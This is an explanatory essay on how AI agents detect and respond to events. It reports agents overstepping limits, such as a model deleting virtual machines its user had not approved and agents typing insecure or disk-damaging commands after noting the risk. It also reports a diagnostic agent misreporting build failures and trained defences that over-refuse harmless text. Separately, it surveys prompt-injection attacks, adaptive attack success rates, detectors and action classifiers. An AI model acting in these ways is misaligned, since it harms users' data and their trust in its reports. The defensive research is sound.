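Sorting by severity puts the worst messages first. If all the errors and warnings fit into the first 15,000 characters, p₁ for a warning in the earlier example goes from 0.15 to 1. But sorting relies on the tool's severity labels, and a tool may well label a nearly full disk as information. Sorting also loses the order of events, which often shows that the first error caused the others, unless each message keeps its original line number.

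Filtering removes the lines least likely to matter. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025), a model replaced a long list of passed tests with a short placeholder and kept the one that failed. A program can also hide every line that appeared in the last successful build. Suppose this leaves 100 of 2,000 lines, one of which matters. A reader that catches 90% of important lines and wrongly flags 1% of the others would make about one false alarm, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. However, this filter also hides warnings that appeared in the last successful build, such as one that the disk is 95% full.

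Filters are hard to evaluate because they both shorten a text and remove distracting content. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared shortening a text blindly with removing only its distracting parts, using four models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The two methods led to different and sometimes opposite conclusions about whether less text helps. Removing only some distractors may also do little, since *The First Drop of Ink* found that accuracy mostly stayed low while even a few hard ones remained.

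A filter should also disclose what it removed. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a study of programs that search code for security holes, requires the report to either name the dropped item or give a count of skipped items that a reader can connect to it. A lower total alone doesn't qualify, and neither does a notice that appears only in the error output. Advice on what to do next also seems to help agents. In *TurnCost*, they narrowed their next query 76.9% of the time when the truncation notice suggested how, and 44.0% of the time when it didn't. There were only 50 notices without a suggestion, and they may have followed different kinds of command.

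Saving the full output to a file avoids the loss, but the agent then has to navigate the file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared the two approaches using a chemistry simulator whose reports are up to 846,800 characters long. Some agents received the report directly, cut to a fixed length, while others read it from a file using a table of contents. The agents with the table of contents computed the correct value about as often as the others but gave it as their answer less often.

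Finally, a second model can read the whole log and pass on only the lines that look important. With the 90% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate, it reduces 2,000 lines to about 21. If the main agent then judges those lines equally well, it flags the important line 81% of the time, and about 80% of its flags are correct. These figures are optimistic because they assume the two models make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the main agent will often misjudge the same lines as the second model.

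The main agent may also trust the log reader too much. In a case from *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding agent had correctly added a style rule to a web page. A diagnostic agent then checked the wrong network ports and reported server errors and a failed build. The coding agent spent 30 rounds changing a configuration file that had no errors, until it reached its step limit. The project's 20 tasks never ran. A log reader that quotes the original lines, with their line numbers and the command that produced them, lets the main agent check the report before repairing anything.

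## Hostile content as something to detect

A web page, email or shared file, unlike a build log, may be written specifically to mislead the agent that reads it. In a prompt injection, the agent usually receives the hostile text and takes it into account. The error comes at the classification stage, when the agent treats a stranger's text as an instruction from someone entitled to give one.

Wang and Zhang, of MIT and the University of Chicago, followed a traceable token through 950 runs with five models, from when a model was exposed to it to when an agent acted on it. All five models were fully exposed, and they differed only in what happened afterwards. Hostile text is also unusual in that overlooking it does little harm. An agent that misses a disk-full error is in trouble, but one that a hostile sentence doesn't affect is safe, although its user doesn't learn of the attempted attack.

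### The police officer and the web page

J3016 defines a remote driver as someone who can operate a vehicle without sitting at its controls. A note to the definition excludes people who merely create conditions that the driving system senses, such as a police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, a driver who flashes their headlamps to encourage overtaking, or a pedestrian whose radio device announces their presence. These people may change what the car does, but they aren't driving it. A remote driver has the authority to overrule the system's steering and speed. A remote assistant, such as the person who recognised the empty bag, can't steer but may give the system new goals.

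People hold these roles because of an arrangement with whoever runs the vehicle, so nobody gains one by sending a message. A man who shouts through a loudspeaker that he is now the remote driver doesn't become the remote driver. Similarly, an order to an agent on a web page is a fact about the page, and writing it doesn't make its author the agent's user.

The comparison is weaker on authority. A car should normally do what the officer says, because police have authority on the road even though they don't operate the car. The note establishes who is driving, but not how the car should respond. Few web authors have comparable authority over someone else's agent, so the driver flashing their headlamps is probably a better match. The flash is useful information and may be good advice, but a careful driver still checks that the road is clear.

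Web pages are full of instructions, such as the commands in an installation guide or the date format required by a booking form. An agent that followed none of them would be useless, so it has to judge whether following each one serves the user's request. If a user asks an agent to work through a colleague's to-do list, that request gives the items on the list some authority, but an instruction to provide the user's passwords goes beyond anything the user had in mind.

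The comparison also fails because cars and agents receive messages differently. A remote driver's commands reach the car over their own connection, and the officer's voice reaches a microphone, so the car can't easily confuse them. An agent's text all enters one prompt, and Zhuowen Liu explains in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) that a model can't tell instructions from data by position alone.

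An agent can misclassify hostile text by obeying it, but also by ignoring it when the task requires processing it as data. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes text that an agent executes, processes as data or ignores, and uses 252 scenarios with tasks such as counting bullet points or copying a paragraph exactly. If the paragraph contains an order, a correct copy includes it. An agent that leaves the order out resists the attack but gives the user a faulty copy, sometimes without mentioning the omission.

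### How hostile text differs from an error message

An error message such as "no space left on device" stays the same as agents get better at detecting it, but an attacker words hostile text to look like ordinary content or a genuine instruction. Hostile text also comes without an exit code. In signal detection terms, the attacker deliberately increases the overlap between the distributions for hostile and ordinary content.

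The attacker can also revise a text that fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across the agents. When an automated attacker could revise each one based on the agent's responses, for up to 64 attempts, success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. *IterInject* (2026) found the same pattern in four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Repeated revision raised the number of successful attacks from 1 to 86 of 248 cases against GLM-5.1, and from 8 to 237 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

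In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic points out that one hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. The attacker doesn't have to choose a target. If a text fooled only 0.2% of 10,000 agents that read it, about 20 would act on it. By contrast, an agent that misreads an error message usually harms one task.

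Attacks also carry over between models. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, put the share that also work on other models at 15% to 50%. In a later public competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

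### How often attacks succeed

Results depend heavily on whether the attacker could adapt and how often they could try. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table gives these conditions for several 2026 tests. The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

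| Test | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark | Not to the model under test; 1,130 fixed attacks selected from those that people wrote against other models | 1 or 15 | Opus 5: 0.2% after 1, 2.0% after 15. GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.1% and 20.0% |
| Public competition | Yes; 464 people who could see the whole conversation | 271,000 in total, against 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
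| Anthropic, coding | To earlier models, on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | Opus 5: 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic, computer use | Yes | 200 per scenario | Opus 5: 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Anthropic, browser | Yes; professional testers | 10 per scenario | Opus 5: 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Yes; automated | Up to 64 per task | Sonnet 5: 30.66% of tasks. GPT-5.5: 65.23% |

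The UK AI Security Institute took part in both of the first two tests. It built the IPI benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, several model developers and CAISI, the institute's American counterpart. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the institute among the partners in the competition paper. The institute also hosts *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues), which describes an earlier competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about once in thirty attempts. The overall rate was almost the same in the 2026 competition, although an attack there counted only if it also met rules on concealment.

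The attempts aren't independent. At 3.1% per attempt, an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20.0%. Attacks seem to fail every time in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successful attempts on Opus 5 came in a single scenario. An agent with a low average rate can therefore still be easy to fool on a particular task.

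How well an agent resists attacks also depends on its training. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, both Anthropic models. In the competition, model family and training method mattered more than raw capability. Extended thinking had no consistent effect. For Opus 4.8, it lowered the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

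*BrowseSafe++* reports a far higher attack success rate for Sonnet 5 than Anthropic does. Part of the gap arises because one test counts attempts and the other counts tasks, and part comes from the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* separates attacks that only change the agent's answer, which succeeded 40.57% of the time, from attacks that change something in the application, which succeeded 7.90% of the time. In Anthropic's test, attackers succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios, or 7.0%. The tests use different sites and attackers, so the similarity between 7.90% and 7.0% may be a coincidence.

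With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the browser test's 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this as a possible solution, while noting that OpenAI had said in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is excellent, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% of such scenarios, and the attackers had only ten attempts at each. However, Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive toward attackers, because real attackers rarely know the deployment they are attacking and risk discovery with every attempt.

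Scores from fixed attacks are harder to interpret. According to a comparison in *SIR* (2026), neither AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, nor the newer RedTeamCUA has an attacker that adapts. Anthropic says that its models have saturated most public benchmarks. Good results can also become outdated quickly. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in February. In the July tests, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, probably because the attacker or the scenarios had become harder.

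More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private and takes its attacks from public competitions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to agent developers, even before they add defences.

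### Training the model to recognise hostile text

For an attack to succeed, the text has to get past any screening, the model has to follow it, and nothing must block the resulting action. These probabilities multiply, like those of the four stages of handling an event. If they are m, f and a, the chance of success is

S = m × f × a

Training and source marking lower f. Separate classifiers lower m, and limits on the agent's actions lower a.

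Developers usually train a model by attacking it automatically, collecting the attacks that work and rewarding the model for resisting them. A larger collection doesn't always make the model more resistant. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other.

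A gap of eight tasks in 40 could be partly chance, but the larger collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this happened because the tools kept rewording a few successful techniques, so the thousands of examples had little variety. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request, which is close to the question raised by the police-officer comparison.

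On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their texts over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Training did not visibly reduce performance on ordinary work. Without attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after training, compared with 61.86% before.

Other trained defences have done worse on harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that these defences relied on where a passage appeared, whether it contained certain words, or what it was about. A model trained this way may refuse a harmless request because it resembles the attacks in its training data, and measuring only how many attacks the model rejects won't reveal this.

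### Marking where text comes from

A developer can try to give the agent something like the car's separate connections by marking text that comes from outside. The program around the model encloses each tool result in special delimiters and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method repeats the user's request after every tool result.

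These methods add little overhead, but the model still has to act on the marks. *VeriGrey* (2026) compared both methods with a detector and with a filter that restricts the agent's tools, using an automated attacker that had partial information about the agent's workings. Neither method reduced successful attacks as much as the tool filter did. Marking also doesn't help with the harder part of the classification, which is deciding which outside instructions to follow. An installation guide and a hostile page are both marked as outside text, but the agent should follow some of the guide's instructions and none of the hostile page's.

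### Separate classifiers and their false alarms

A detector is a small model that reads each tool result before the agent does and drops anything that looks like an injection. Developers can add one without changing the agent. But when a detector drops a harmless result, the user's task may fail.

Liu tested 15 detectors on results that agents' tools return. For harmless examples, he replayed the correct tool calls, without attacks, for AgentDojo's 97 tasks and for τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. He then added attacks, for example in product names, which marketplace sellers write. He also used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code containing hostile text. The table shows five of the detectors. The columns on harmless text show results on AgentDojo at each detector's default threshold. The other columns show how many attacks each detector caught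 when its threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
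| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible injection score. Its developers trained it on complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its high score on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs was trained on text that resembles what agents read, and it led on both agent benchmarks. A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked one that stops more than half of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. False-alarm rates varied less between the two agent benchmarks than detection rates did.

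With a 1% false-alarm rate, a task with 50 tool results has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Attacks are also rare, so most flags would be false, as in the log example. If one result in 10,000 is hostile, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be a real attack at that false-alarm rate, even with a detector that catches 82% of attacks. Because of this imbalance, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites a very low false-alarm rate as a primary requirement for any detector in real use.

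The catch rates in the table are upper bounds, because Liu used fixed attacks and an attacker who targeted a particular detector would evade it more often. He also tried two general language models as judges, giving them the user's request and asking whether the tool result was meant to make the assistant do something else. The judges caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors, and at most 15% on BIPIA. Knowing the user's request doesn't seem to be enough by itself to detect attacks reliably.

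In *VeriGrey*, a detector cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 85.0% to 50.4%. Anthropic's detectors, called probes, blocked about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking in the coding test, but only about 28% in the computer-use test. Its tables report how many attacks got through, but not how often the probes flagged harmless text. Screening everything also adds delay. *CausalArmor* (2026) proposes to limit both the delay and the loss of task success by doing the resource-intensive cleaning of a text only when it is worthwhile.

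### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

The remaining approach assumes that the agent will sometimes be wrong. A tool filter leaves the agent only the tools that the user's task seems to need, so an agent summarising a web page may have no way to send email. In *VeriGrey*, the filter reduced success on ordinary tasks only from 85.0% to 81.7%. Attacks succeeded 17.4% of the time with the filter and 21.6% with the detector. Against a simpler attacker with no inside information, the detector did better, with attacks succeeding 5.2% of the time compared with 12.8% for the filter.

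Ordinary code can enforce some limits without relying on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a program that checked each response before delivery, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Most filters would have a harder task, because searching a response for a known secret is much simpler than deciding whether the user would have wanted a particular email sent. Microsoft's FIDES uses a broader approach called information-flow control, in which a program tracks where data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it.

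Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Together they reduced successful browser attacks on Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. That is plausible for attacks written against one layer, but an attacker who can test texts against both may find one that passes. A classifier on outgoing actions is like automatic emergency braking, which can prevent a crash without taking over the driving.

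Limits on actions can't stop an attack that only changes what the agent tells its user. If a hostile review persuades a shopping agent to recommend a bad product, the agent has called no forbidden tool and sent no data. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 was much more vulnerable to attacks of this kind (81.43%) than to attacks that changed something in the application (28.52%). The user may be the only one who can notice the attack, and may have no reason to doubt the answer.

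## Choosing a response to what has been noticed

A software agent can notice an event, classify it correctly and still respond badly, for example by deleting the user's photographs to free space on a full disk. This is a failure at the fourth stage, and it can happen in ordinary conditions. SAE International counts even urgent responses to objects and events as normal operation, as long as the vehicle is inside its ODD and no failure affects the driving. Handing over control or stopping when conditions go beyond the design is a separate problem.

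J3016's definition of OEDR includes carrying out an "appropriate" response, meaning whatever is needed to complete the driving task or the fallback. This standard works fairly well for cars because avoiding collisions is part of driving. But a software agent can complete a task in ways its user would never have accepted, so completing the task isn't enough to make its response appropriate.

### Six ways to respond

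The table lists an agent's main options, roughly in order of how much they commit it to.

| Response | In the disk-full case | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | Check the free space and the largest folders | One more read, which changes nothing |
| Retry | Run the build again | Repeating an action, which is harmless for a build but not for a payment |
| Work around | Build on another disk | A new action that the user didn't request |
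| Undo | Remove the half-built files and restore the previous version | Losing some work, possibly including someone else's |
| Ask | Ask the user which files can go | The user's time, and a wait |
| Stop and report | Leave the disk alone and explain why there is no program | Giving up the task for now |

The order is only rough, because a question changes nothing in the environment and a workaround can do a lot of damage. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) asked agents to create a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk. Stopping when the graphical tool failed would have done no harm, but agents went on to try powerful terminal commands, which sometimes damaged the disk's partition table so badly that the machine no longer started.

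The suitable response depends mainly on whether the agent can reverse its next action, how sure it is of its classification, and how much harm a delay would do.

### When to continue and when to ask

Suppose an agent finds a large folder called "old_backup" and concludes that it can delete it. Let p be the probability that the agent has misread the situation, D the damage if it continues on that misreading, and q the cost of a question. If the user always answers correctly, asking is better on average when

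p × D > q

A wrong deletion might lose the user 1,000 minutes of work, while a question might take 10 minutes, including the interruption. With a 5% chance of a misread, continuing would lose 50 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At a 0.5% chance, continuing would lose 5 minutes on average, so the agent should continue. At 1%, the expected loss is the same either way.

Looking again is often better than acting immediately or asking right away. Suppose that opening the folder takes one minute and reveals 90% of misreads with no false alarms, and that the agent asks only if it finds a problem.

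| Expected cost in minutes | 5% chance of a misread | 0.5% chance of a misread |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 50 | 5 |
| Ask | 10 | 10 |
| Look again, then continue or ask | 6.5 | 1.5 |

An action that is easier to reverse has a smaller D. If the agent moves the folder to another disk instead of deleting it, and moving it back takes 20 minutes, the expected loss at a 5% chance falls from 50 minutes to 1. Delay increases q. If the user is away and waiting would add 60 minutes, asking would lose 70 minutes, so continuing with the deletion is better than asking, and moving the folder is better still. The agent can also lose less time to a delay by doing other parts of the task while it waits.

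Estimating p is the hard part, because the agent has to judge how likely its own classification is to be wrong. Agents accept most plausible wrong values without comment, so their estimates are probably too low. An agent that puts the chance at 0.5% when it is really 5% will continue and lose an average of 50 minutes instead of the 10 it would lose by asking. Asking when the chance is really 0.5% wastes less time, since it loses 10 minutes instead of an average of 5. In this example, an agent that is unsure of its estimate should ask.

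The estimate matters less when the damage is very large. If the folder were the only copy of a year's work, worth 100,000 minutes, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a misread exceeds 0.01%. No agent can plausibly be that sure, so a fixed rule to ask before deleting the only copy of something would work as well as the calculation.

### The empty bag

In J3016's example of the empty bag in the road, the vehicle's stop turned out to be unnecessary, but it was reasonable given what the system had determined by then, because hitting something solid would do far more harm than a short wait.

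Asking the remote assistant helped because a person could interpret the same camera pictures better. Asking an agent's user can be more valuable, because the user often knows things the agent can't observe, such as whether anyone still needs the old backup. But the remote assistant had the pictures to work from, and a user who receives only "May I continue?" has much less to go on than one who receives the folder's name, size and latest date.

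A system can also ask for help without handing over the work, because a remote assistant gives only information or advice. In another of J3016's examples, a vehicle can't get past unannounced roadworks, and the assistant gives it a path around them.

Needless stops are failures too. A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind, and a taxi that waits for an assistant at every bag will annoy its passengers. Suppose an agent's task has 40 steps, each with a 0.5% chance of a misread, and the figures above apply. Asking at every step would take 400 minutes to avoid 200 minutes of expected damage, yet an agent that did so would get a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful actions.

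### Noticing a problem and going ahead anyway

Shayegani and colleagues use the term "blind goal-directedness" for a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 desktop tasks, 30 of each of three kinds. Some look harmless until the agent opens a file and finds, for instance, a threat that it is supposed to post as a comment. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to tidy a folder by running "a script" when the folder contains two, one of which deletes everything. The rest are contradictory or impossible, like the swap partition example.

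Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, agents showed an intention to go ahead in 80.8% of tasks on average and did so in 41.3%. The smallest models went ahead least often, mainly because they were bad at using the computer. These rates don't indicate how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

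The individual runs are more useful here because they show whether an agent failed to detect a problem or failed to respond to it. GPT-4.1 repeated the threatening text and then planned where to click to copy it. Its reasoning never treated the text as a problem, so this looks like a failure to classify. In another task, a user asked for confidential files to be protected by giving everyone full access to them. The model o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, recommended a setting that restricts access to the owner, and then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the 20,000 GB partition was unsafe and unrealistic, but continued because the user had requested it. In the last two runs, the agent had found the problem and could easily have asked the user or stopped.

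Adding an instruction to pause and reflect before each step reduced the average rate from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. But Shayegani and colleagues found that such instructions made the gap between reasoning and action more evident, since agents described the risks more explicitly and sometimes proceeded anyway. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be failures to respond to risks that the agents would not have detected without the instruction.

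Newer models still take actions like these. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the absolute rates remain low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case from the card in which a user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent evidently noticed that it couldn't find them, but it deleted work on three others without asking. According to eWeek, OpenAI warns in the card that the model can assume an action is permitted unless someone has explicitly prohibited it, and recommends supervision during longer coding jobs.

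Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of tests for destructive actions, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. The summary nevertheless describes Mythos Preview as the model with the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because a more capable model can do more harm and people have less incentive to oversee it. In terms of the rule, p fell while D rose, and a model that errs a tenth as often causes as much expected damage if each error does ten times as much harm.

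### How much noticing helps

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured noticing and repairing mistakes separately. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks and found the mistake that had caused each failure. They then restored the computer to its state at that point, or up to 25 steps later, and had the same agent continue with its own history, without telling it that anything was wrong.

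The highest rate of recognising the problem was 44.0%, by Claude Opus 4.8 five steps after the mistake, but it didn't fully complete any of those tasks in three attempts. The highest completion rate was 25.5%, by GPT-5.5 at 20 steps. Averaged over the six agents, runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% of the time when it didn't.

About 84% of the runs that got past the detection stage still failed. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. These results may overstate how badly agents respond in general, because every case came from a task that the agent had already failed once.

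A mistake can become easier to notice but harder to repair as time passes. GPT-5.5's recognition rate rose from 16.2% at 20 steps after the mistake to 21.0% at 25 steps, while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the mistake's effects had spread and become more visible, but the screenshot showing its cause had dropped out of the agent's history, which held only the latest 20 screenshots. The comparison isn't exact because fewer runs were long enough to test at 25 steps.

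### Waiting for the agent to recover

A person or program watching an agent also has to choose whether to act at once or wait. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs for *When to Intervene?* and found that agents fixed 725 of the errors without help. Agents fixed 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Half of the desktop recoveries took two steps or fewer, though one took 78. Agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time they took to correct it varied more.

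These agents appear to recover much better than those in *CUA-Recovery*, but the two studies measure recovery differently. Duan and colleagues include any local error, such as typing an airport code into the address bar, and count it as fixed once that obstacle is gone. Hu and colleagues include only errors that made a whole task fail, and require the whole task to succeed.

Fixing only some errors may do little to help an agent complete a task. In the study by Duan and colleagues, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 20.6% of those in which they fixed none, and 18.0% of those in which they fixed only some. Harder tasks probably produce more errors that agents can't fix, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

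Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would fix it. Their method caught 59% to 75% of the errors that remained unresolved, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They didn't test whether intervening after a warning would have helped. Since most recoveries are quick, waiting two or three steps seems a sensible default, unless one of those steps is irreversible.

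### Retries that keep failing

A retry makes sense if the fault might be temporary, such as an overloaded server. Suppose half of all faults are temporary, and a retry works half the time on a temporary fault but never on a permanent one. The first retry has a 25% chance of working. Each failure makes it more likely that the fault is permanent, so the third retry has a 10% chance and the sixth only 1.5%. An agent that runs the same build on the same full disk for the sixth time has almost certainly chosen the wrong response, even if it read the error correctly every time.

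An agent can also repeat its actions when no error message appears. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already found that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between their pages. In *Just Do It!?*, some agents scrolled endlessly through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago, which cannot exist because YouTube launched in 2005.

Loops affect some models much more than others. When Gan and colleagues forced Android agents through repeated states, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fell from completing 62.7% of tasks to 36.9%, while the larger GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think fell only from 69.5% to 68.2%. A program running the model can at least count identical actions and results, and require a different response after the third. This check would miss an agent that slightly rewords the same failing command each time.

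### Training agents to recover

Most training examples show tasks going well, so a model trained on them sees few repairs. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) built examples of repair by searching through many possible runs of the same task. The model picked out the first step in a failed run that it could recognise as wrong, and *Agent-R* joined the run up to that step to a correct run that branched off at the same point. Agents trained on these spliced runs got stuck in loops less often and scored 5.59% better in three test environments than agents trained by other methods.

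*ReTerm* (2026) applies a similar idea to command-line agents. A stronger model takes over from the agent's failed state and finishes the task. A filter discards recoveries in which the stronger model keeps repeating unsuccessful commands, because training on them could teach the agent the habit that the training is meant to remove.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries from real failures, averaging 60 steps. They gave the model hints about the earlier mistake while it produced the recoveries, then removed the hints from the training examples so it would learn to find mistakes unaided. The rate at which it recognized its own failures rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on a similar amount of successful work from the same tasks raised this rate only to 23.6%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the recovery examples. The share of tasks it completed from a clean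 start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5%.

The model improved less at repairing mistakes than at noticing them. When it took over immediately after the mistake, it completed 4.7% of tasks, up from 1.2%. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it still completed none. It did earn more partial credit.

*Agent-Reflex* (2026) uses separate exercises to train agents to repair an error on the spot, restart the whole task when the original plan was wrong, and follow a correction from a simulated user. In the last exercise, the user speaks first, so the agent gets no practice in deciding when to ask.

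## Recognising that conditions have gone beyond what the agent was designed for

Retrying, undoing and asking are responses for normal conditions. They may be wrong if an event shows that the agent is outside the conditions its developers planned for. A full disk is an ordinary problem for a coding agent. But if the agent learns that the disk is on the server that runs a company's live website, freeing space becomes a different and riskier job, even though the error message is the same.

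### ODD exit at Levels 3 and 4

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether conditions suit the feature and recognises when they leave its ODD. The system takes over this job at Level 3, the same level at which it takes over OEDR. SAE International expects every Level 3 or 4 feature to monitor whether it is within its limits while it is on, and not to switch on outside them.

A Level 3 system must recognise that it is about to exceed a limit and issue a request to intervene early enough for the user to respond. In one of J3016's examples, emergency workers at a serious crash are directing motorway traffic down an exit road, so the system asks the user to take over. A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself and stays engaged until it has reached a minimal risk condition or a person takes over the driving.

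SAE International allows a system to operate briefly outside its ODD during the fallback. This is necessary because a car that runs into thick fog still has to drive through some of it to reach the hard shoulder. The system therefore has to work slightly beyond its limits, at least well enough to stop.

A brief change in conditions doesn't necessarily count as going beyond what the system was designed for. In J3016's lane-lines example, the motorway feature gets through a short gap in the lines and continues normally when they reappear. It asks the user to take over at a second gap, which differs only in being longer.

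J3016 doesn't specify how long is too long, but a calculation sets an upper limit. If the feature can safely compensate for C seconds and the user needs H seconds to take over, it has to request a takeover no later than C − H seconds after the lines disappear. With C at 25 and H at 10, it can wait up to 15 seconds to see whether the lines come back. If C is smaller than H, a request made when the lines disappear is too late, and the feature needs advance warning, for example from a map that shows the gap.

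A difficult situation can still be within the ODD. In J3016's example, a driverless vehicle that needs a remote assistant to get past unannounced roadworks hasn't left its ODD. A feature can also be outside its ODD on an easy road, because every condition in the ODD must hold for it to operate as designed. If an agent's ODD had seven independent conditions and each held in 99% of tasks, all seven would hold in about 93%, so about one task in 15 would fall outside the ODD.

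Level 5 systems have no ODD, but under J3016 they should still pull over and wait if a flood or a white-out snowstorm makes the road unmanageable for any driver. An agent with no restrictions on its tasks would likewise need a safe way to stop.

### What the United Nations requires

J3016 isn't binding, but *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets binding rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver stays available to take over. The United Nations' treaty record gives its entry into force as 22 January 2021 and lists 57 parties. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

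The regulation calls the request to the driver a "transition demand", and the deadline for issuing one depends on the cause.

| Cause | Examples | When the system must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The car's motorway exit | Early enough that the car would stop before the event if nobody took over |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling from a lorry | On detecting it |
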